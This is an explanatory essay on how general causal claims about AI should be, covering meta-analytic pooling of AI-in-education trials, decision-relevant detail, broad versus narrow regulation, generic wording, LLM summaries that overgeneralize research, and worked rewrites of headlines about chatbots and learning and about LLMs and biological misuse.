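A trial gets half the weight when it has 4σ²/τ² students. In Strohmaier and colleagues' living review of AI and mathematics learning, effects varied between studies with a standard deviation of 0.42, so a fair trial with about 23 of a school's own students would count for as much as the average of all 37 studies. A trial that small is very imprecise, so the comparison mainly illustrates how little one school can learn from the average.

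Researchers use similar methods to compare AI models. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) criticises leaderboards that score each subject area separately, because a model's results in one area carry information about its ability in others. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) simulates two models answering questions in three tasks, one of which has few questions. Comparing simple averages misses a real difference between the models, since the interval for that difference (−0.059 to 0.0097) includes zero. Partial pooling reduces the noise from the small task.

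The result still depends on which mean the researchers choose. Suppose half of the invented chatbots are tutor-style, with an average effect of +0.20 SD, and the other half are open chatbots with an average of zero. The estimate for the chatbot with 25 students becomes +0.14 if it is tutor-style and −0.03 if it is open. The researchers therefore have to decide whether "tutor-style" is a sensible category before they apply the formula.

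Partial pooling also can't replace missing comparisons. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examines leaderboards for AI agents, which combine a model with a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and carry out tasks. If some models ran only on one group of scaffolds, and the remaining models ran only on other scaffolds, the analysis can still estimate the difference between the two groups of models. But that estimate comes from the statistical assumptions, because no model in one group shared a scaffold with a model in the other.

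### What the decision-maker can change

Precise information about a narrow category can be useless to someone deciding what to do. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo imagine that one brand of cigarettes is slightly more likely than others to cause lung cancer. A claim that distinguishes the brands contains more information than "smoking causes lung cancer", but someone who wants to avoid lung cancer should not smoke any brand, so they need only the general claim.

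Kinney and Lombrozo measure the value of a detail by how much a decision-maker would pay to learn it before acting. If the decision would be the same either way, the detail is worth nothing. In three experiments, they found that participants accepted broader causal claims more readily when the missing detail didn't matter to the decision. This is evidence about how people choose between claims, but it doesn't establish that they choose well.

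Woodward, replying to the commentary, finds this mostly plausible but doubts that there is one correct way to balance detail against other goals. People differ in what they want and in how hard information is for them to get. This is a real problem for a general theory of causation, but a smaller one for a school or a regulator, which can list its options and ask whether a detail would change its choice.

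Suppose a school can ban chatbots, allow open access to an ordinary one, or buy a tutor-style system. The tutor costs money that could otherwise raise scores by 0.04 SD, so the school subtracts that from the tutor's benefit. The school has read a review in which 70% of the students used open chatbots and 30% used tutors. If the review's average effect is negative, the school bans chatbots, and if it is positive, the school allows open access. The table shows the results in four invented cases.

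| Effect of open access | Effect of tutor, before cost | Review's average | Choice based on the average | Best choice | Loss from following the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.075 | Ban | Tutor | 0.06 SD |
| −0.10 | +0.30 | +0.02 | Open access | Tutor | 0.36 SD |
| −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.12 | Ban | Ban | None |
| +0.10 | +0.12 | +0.106 | Open access | Open access | None |

The second case is the worst because the large benefit from tutors makes the average positive, so the school allows open access, the only option that lowers scores. In the last two cases, the school can safely ignore the difference between the systems. In the fourth case, the tutor is slightly better than open access, but not by enough to cover its cost.

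A school that can't afford the tutor is choosing between open access and a ban, so it needs to know the effect of open access, not an average that includes tutors. In the first case, the average would lead the school to ban chatbots, which would be the right decision. In the second case, the average would still mislead it.

Schools can only estimate these effects, and a narrow estimate can mislead them too. Suppose the tutor's gain of 0.10 SD in the first case comes from a trial with 100 students, and τ is again 0.20. Pulling the estimate halfway towards the review's average of −0.075 leaves about +0.01, which is less than the tutor costs. If the trial had 1,600 students, the adjusted estimate would be about +0.09, and the tutor would be worth buying. A school with only the small trial could reasonably keep its ban and test the tutor in a few classes.

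Different people can act at different levels. A teacher can change an assignment, a school can change a product, and a developer can change the default setting for everyone. A legislature may be able to do little more than regulate broad categories such as "chatbots" or "AI companions". Researchers can help all of them by reporting the effect for each version as well as the average.

### The case for broad claims

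"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a broad claim that covers every brand and doesn't specify how much people smoke or for how long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* defends it against philosophers who think that naming the particular carcinogens in smoke would give a deeper explanation. The entry argues that smoking makes a difference to all or most cases, while any one carcinogen makes a difference to only a narrow subset. Public health campaigns therefore target smoking.

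A narrower claim can even be dangerous. Many smokers switched to "light" cigarettes because they thought these were safer, and then inhaled more deeply or smoked more. Warnings about high-tar cigarettes gave them a reason to switch when they should have quit. Similarly, a warning about one chatbot could lead students to switch to another that also does their homework.

Laws often have to use broad categories. A rule that named particular model versions would be out of date within months, and a company could avoid it by releasing a new version. An official checking compliance would also find it much easier to tell whether a school uses a chatbot than whether the chatbot's hints are good enough.

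The strongest practical argument for broad claims is that "it depends" can delay action indefinitely. If each of the six blanks in "chatbots harm learning" had only five possible entries, there would be 15,625 versions of the claim. Nobody will test them all, so a company that dislikes a finding can always point to an untested version. Tobacco companies used this kind of argument for decades. They funded research into whether some people were naturally prone to lung cancer, and insisted that whether smoking caused it was still an open question long after the evidence was overwhelming.

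Effects do vary, and that variation shouldn't be ignored. But people who argue for waiting because "it depends" should have to say what the effect depends on, in which direction, and how the difference would change the decision. If they can't, their objection isn't a reason to wait.

Waiting for better evidence is also a choice with its own downsides. In the first of the four school cases, the tutor is the best option. Keeping open access in the meantime leaves students 0.21 SD worse off than the tutor would, whereas a temporary ban leaves them 0.06 SD worse off. Uncertainty about which chatbots are harmful may be a reason to act cautiously, but rarely a reason to leave everything as it is.

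### The case against them

Broad claims unfairly count against safe products. A school that bans "chatbots" because of GPT Base also bans GPT Tutor, for which the Turkish trial found almost no loss. Safeguards cost money and may make a product less popular, so developers have little reason to add them if customers and regulators will treat all products alike.

Developers have only a weak incentive to reduce harmful behaviour, even when regulators respond to evidence about the whole category of products. Suppose regulators judge nine equally popular products by their average rate of harmful behaviour. A developer that cuts its own product's rate by nine percentage points lowers the average by only one. That developer pays for the whole improvement, but its eight competitors benefit equally from the lower average.

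The same averaging also helps sellers of harmful products. A company can claim that "AI tutoring improves learning" to advertise a chatbot that gives answers, even if all the evidence comes from systems that give hints. In the second school case, the seller of an open chatbot could cite a genuine review's positive average to promote a product that lowers scores.

This case is strongest when safe and harmful designs both exist and buyers can tell them apart. It is weaker for cigarettes, because no brand is safe. It is also weaker when safeguards are easy to remove, as they are for models that people can download and modify.

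Regulators can avoid much of the conflict by combining a broad rule with narrow exemptions. They could restrict chatbots in schools by default and exempt any product whose developer shows, in a trial of adequate size, that the loss in students' unassisted scores is below a stated limit. The rule would apply to new products immediately, and developers of safer products would have a reason to test them. The burden of proof would also fall on developers, who have the best access to the product.

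Under such a rule, small developers may be unable to pay for trials, and a large one could run several and publish only the best results. Regulators would need to register trials in advance and perhaps fund some. They would also have to decide which updates are big enough to require a new trial.

### Four questions to ask of a claim

Someone deciding how general to make a claim can ask four questions about the category it covers:

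1. Is the sign of the effect the same across versions?
2. Is the remaining variation small beside the decision threshold?
3. Can anyone act at this level?
4. Do data exist at this level?

The first question is about the true effects, so counting significant results isn't enough. A few negative estimates among small trials may be due to chance. A better guide is the share of versions that probably have an effect in the opposite direction, which a prediction interval helps to estimate. For AI in education as a whole, Bartoš and colleagues' results imply that this share is about 41%, so neither "AI improves learning" nor "AI harms learning" passes.

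For the second question, the threshold is the effect at which the decision-maker would switch to another option. In the school example, a tutor has to raise scores by at least 0.04 SD to be worth its cost. If tutors raise scores by 0.10 SD on average with a τ of 0.20, about 38% of them fall short, so the claim "tutor-style systems are worth buying" is too broad. With a τ of 0.03, only about 2% would fall short. As a rule of thumb, the average should be at least two τ from the threshold to support a general claim.

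These two questions can have different answers for the same category. Every tutor might help a little, but many might cost more than they are worth. Or effects might range from −0.02 to +0.02 SD, which vary in sign but are too small to matter to any school. In that case, "These chatbots make little difference to scores" would be a good broad claim.

An answer to the third question must name a particular person or organisation and a particular option they have. A government can act on a claim about models that anyone can download when deciding whether to restrict their release, but it can't recall the copies afterwards. A claim about students with a certain learning style is little use to a teacher who can't identify them. A category that nobody can act on may still be scientifically interesting, but a claim meant to guide decisions should use the nearest category that somebody can act on.

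The fourth question is how many versions, as well as how many people, researchers have tested. Unless they have tested at least a few versions, any answers to the first two questions are assumptions.

The answers may point to different levels. For example, a school may need to know about one product when the only data are about chatbots in general. It can then use the overall mean, with an interval wide enough to include the variation between products, and prefer an option that is easy to reverse, such as a one-term trial in half its classes. If the sign of the effect varies and nobody knows which feature explains why, as in the education meta-analyses, guessing at a narrower category won't help, so it is better to keep the broad one and report how widely the effects vary.

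## Wording a claim and checking one

A broad claim can be the right choice and still mislead readers who take it more broadly than its author meant. "Chatbots harm learning" could mean that all chatbots do, most do or some do, and readers can't tell which from the sentence.

### Generic sentences

A sentence like this is a **generic**, which *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) defines as a present-tense generalization about a category without a quantifier such as "some" or "many". "LLMs increase misuse" is another generic.

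A generic statement can be true despite exceptions. "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though male ducks don't. The finding that GPT Tutor did the Turkish students almost no harm therefore doesn't refute "chatbots harm learning", yet someone who believes the generic will probably expect GPT Tutor to be harmful. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) reports that people also need very little evidence to accept a generic as true.

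Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues (2019) examined nearly 1,150 psychology articles and found generic language in 89% of the research summaries, according to UC Santa Cruz (2019). They also found that readers judged results worded generically to be more important and more widely applicable than results worded more narrowly.

Papers about AI have the same problem. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, estimate that 52.5% of abstracts of papers evaluating LLMs state conclusions about "AI" as a category. They imagine a study of GPT-4o mini with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. Its abstract concludes that LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper turns this into "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".

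Including a paragraph on limitations doesn't stop researchers from overgeneralizing. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* found that in more than half of articles, medical researchers made broad claims despite reporting limits on how far their results generalize.

Putting a claim in the past tense may not be enough to stop the public from reading it too broadly. Clelland and Haigh showed people different versions of real headlines, such as "Exercise helps teens quit smoking". Changing "helps" to "helped" did not change how widely people thought the result applied, while changing "teens" to "some teens" made them think it applied slightly less widely.

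Peters and colleagues found an effect of tense when 432 people and two LLMs rated 18 research conclusions. Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower for generalizability on a five-point scale, but the drop was larger among psychologists than among laypeople. A scientist could therefore think that a past-tense verb such as "lowered" has limited a claim when many readers haven't noticed the limit. Past-tense claims also scored slightly higher for credibility than generics, so narrower wording doesn't have to make a result less convincing.

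Some generic claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", mislead hardly anyone. A generic claim about chatbots is riskier because its exceptions include products that a school could buy.

### When a language model writes the summary

Many people now learn about research from chatbot summaries. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it was generic, used the present tense or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one when the researchers simply asked for a summary.

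| Model family | Summaries with a generalized conclusion, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo 34%, GPT-4 Turbo 50%, ChatGPT-4o 65%, ChatGPT-4.5 41% |
| LLaMA | LLaMA 2 51%, LLaMA 3.3 89% |
| Claude | Claude 2 19%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40% |
| DeepSeek | 46% |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that the Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the original texts, and they suggest using Claude for summaries. That is too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its rate of generalized conclusions was one percentage point below that of ChatGPT-4.5, whose difference from the originals just reached statistical significance. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion across the models tested with that instruction.

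News coverage of the study oversimplified its findings, the same fault the study describes in chatbots. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. The comparison with experts covered only 600 of those summaries, and none were by Llama.

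Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest models in March 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with the models of late 2026. Two other studies provide related evidence on models released in between. In the 2026 study of generics, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated scientific conclusions as more generalizable than laypeople did, but rating a sentence is a different task from writing a summary. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 summarize a medical consensus on knee rehabilitation, but one document is a very small sample for judging research summaries in general.

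Anyone who uses a chatbot to draft a summary should therefore compare its conclusion with the original and look for missing quantities, changes of tense and new recommendations. Giving the chatbot the full paper also helps. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, one LLM's interpretation of the main result was stronger when based on the abstract than when based on the discussion section.

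### A template for one trial

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a sentence template for reporting a trial. The table fills in this template for the group that used GPT Base in the Turkish maths trial.

| Part of the template | GPT Base |
|---|---|
| Population and task | Students at one Turkish high school, practising maths |
| Access condition | Assignment to a class with GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot that usually gave answers on request |
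| Effect, with its interval | 5.4 points out of 100 lower (95% interval 1.1 to 9.7) |
| Outcome | Exam score without AI |
| Counterfactual (the control condition) | Course books and notes |
| Period | Four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 |
| Limit | Other chatbots, use at home and lasting effects require more evidence |

The paper treats a claim that can't be put in this form as a likely overreach. This is a good test of a causal claim from one trial, but it would wrongly flag some other claims. The template has no place for how much effects vary, which a meta-analysis has to report. It also doesn't suit judgements like the one in GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026), which no single trial could settle because they depend on many effects and on how much people care about each.

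The paper also has 33 guidelines, each with practical steps, a rationale and the stage of research it applies to. They cover planning (choosing one main outcome in advance), running the trial (tracking who really used the AI) and reporting (including harms such as lost skills). One is that a title should include the study design, the population, the AI tool and the comparison. Liu and colleagues titled the paper on their ten-minute trials *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. That title has none of the four, although the abstract gives the design and the number of participants. A title with all four would be long, but adding "in randomized trials of brief use" would help.

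According to the paper, the framework has had no systematic community review or pilot, and nobody has measured whether following it improves research. Much of it comes from long-established methods, but the combination and the parts specific to AI are new. The paper recommends expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses the framework to design or judge studies. For now, it is safer to treat the guidelines as a list of things to consider than as a standard that a study can pass or fail.

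### Rewriting "chatbots harm learning"

The completed template is accurate but too narrow for most schools, which can't buy GPT Base and don't teach those students. The headline is too broad. A usable claim lies somewhere between them, and an author can reach it in steps:

1. **Name the feature that matters.** "Chatbots that give students answers harm learning." This no longer covers GPT Tutor.
2. **Replace "learning" with the outcome.** "Chatbots that give students answers lower their scores on later tests without AI."
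3. **Add the comparison.** "Chatbots that give students answers lower their scores on later tests without AI, compared with practising from course books."
4. **Check other evidence.** Ordinary ChatGPT also gives answers on request, and Contractor and Reyes found that access to it raised undergraduates' scores on a test without help. The sign of the effect varies within the category, so "lower" has to become "can lower".
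5. **Add the size and the limits.** "Can" is a weak word, since a single case makes it true. Readers need to know how large the effect was and where it occurred.

For a school choosing a chatbot, the result might read:

Chatbots that give students answers can lower their scores on later tests without AI. In a randomized trial at one Turkish high school in 2023, students with such a chatbot scored about 5 points out of 100 lower than students with course books. A version that gave hints removed most of the loss. But in another trial, American undergraduates with access to ChatGPT scored about 7 percentage points higher than those with web search alone. Neither trial measured effects over a whole school year.

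A newspaper has less space, but "Chatbot that gave answers lowered maths scores in Turkish trial" is still short enough for a headline.

### Rewriting "LLMs increase misuse"

This claim needs bigger changes because the biology studies didn't measure misuse. Each row of the table fixes the problem in the row above.

| Wording | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| LLMs increase misuse. | Nobody counted attempts or attacks. |
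| LLMs make people better at building biological weapons. | Participants answered questions and did stand-in tasks, and nobody built a weapon. |
| LLMs help novices with biology. | The results differed between computer tasks and laboratory work. |
| LLMs help novices with biology on a computer but not in a laboratory. | The laboratory trial was too small to rule out a large benefit. |
| Mid-2025 LLMs helped novices with biology on a computer, and their effect in a laboratory is uncertain. | Readers don't know the comparison or how large the effects were. |

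An author could also make this claim too narrow: "In the summer of 2025, 5.2% of novices with LLMs and 6.6% of those with only the internet finished three laboratory tasks." Every figure is right, but an official deciding whether new models need safeguards can't do much with it, and might wrongly find it reassuring. A version for that official could be:

> LLMs from around mid-2025 made novices more accurate on biology questions and computer tasks than the internet alone did (over 17% compared with about 5%). A laboratory trial with 153 novices found no clear difference in how many finished the main tasks, but could not rule out a doubling. Newer models give more accurate advice on at least one of those tasks. Neither study measured how many people would attempt an attack or how much AI would help experts.

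The date matters especially here because Rodriguez and colleagues found bad advice in the older models' answers. Authors often omit such details. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 recent studies of generative AI and found that only seven gave a precise identifier for the model. Iacono chose the studies by hand, so the proportion may differ in the field as a whole.

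### A checklist for readers

Readers of a headline or policy brief can often spot a missing detail from the wording alone.

| Fault | Sign in the text |
|---|---|
| No particular system | The subject is "AI", "chatbots" or "LLMs", with no product or version |
| No comparison | "Improves", "worsens" or "lower", with no "than" or "compared with" |
| A different outcome | A big word such as "learning" or "misuse" at the top, and a quiz score or set task further down |
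| Unsupported cause | "Cuts" or "boosts" at the top, and "users and non-users" or "linked to" further down |
| Unclear size | A percentage without the starting figure or a margin of error |
| Hidden variation | One number for everyone, with no range or separate groups |
| No date | The present tense, with no mention of when the testing took place |
| A leap to advice | "Should", when the study measured an effect but didn't compare policies |

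A reader who notices one of these signs can check the article or the original paper, which may contain the missing detail. A headline can be faulty even when the study behind it is sound.

In July 2026, the South China Morning Post published an article on AI use among Chinese students under two headlines. One is the cautious *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026). The other begins "AI homework tools cut exam scores by 20%" and gives the number of students as 26,000. The World Bank later described what is apparently the same study as covering about 27,000 students.

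The second headline correctly gives the outcome the researchers measured, exam scores, and includes the country. Its main fault is the causal verb "cut", because the students chose whether to use AI. "Could reduce" is better, though readers may take it as a prediction rather than as doubt about the cause.

The size of the drop is also unclear, since a 20% drop from an average of 70 would be 14 points, not 20. "AI homework tools" covers many products and uses. The headline doesn't give a date for the data, and "cut" could be past or present tense.

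A more accurate headline of about the same length would be "Chinese students who used AI for homework scored a fifth lower than non-users". It includes the comparison and removes the causal verb. The first paragraph of the article could explain that the students chose whether to use AI and state when the researchers collected the scores.
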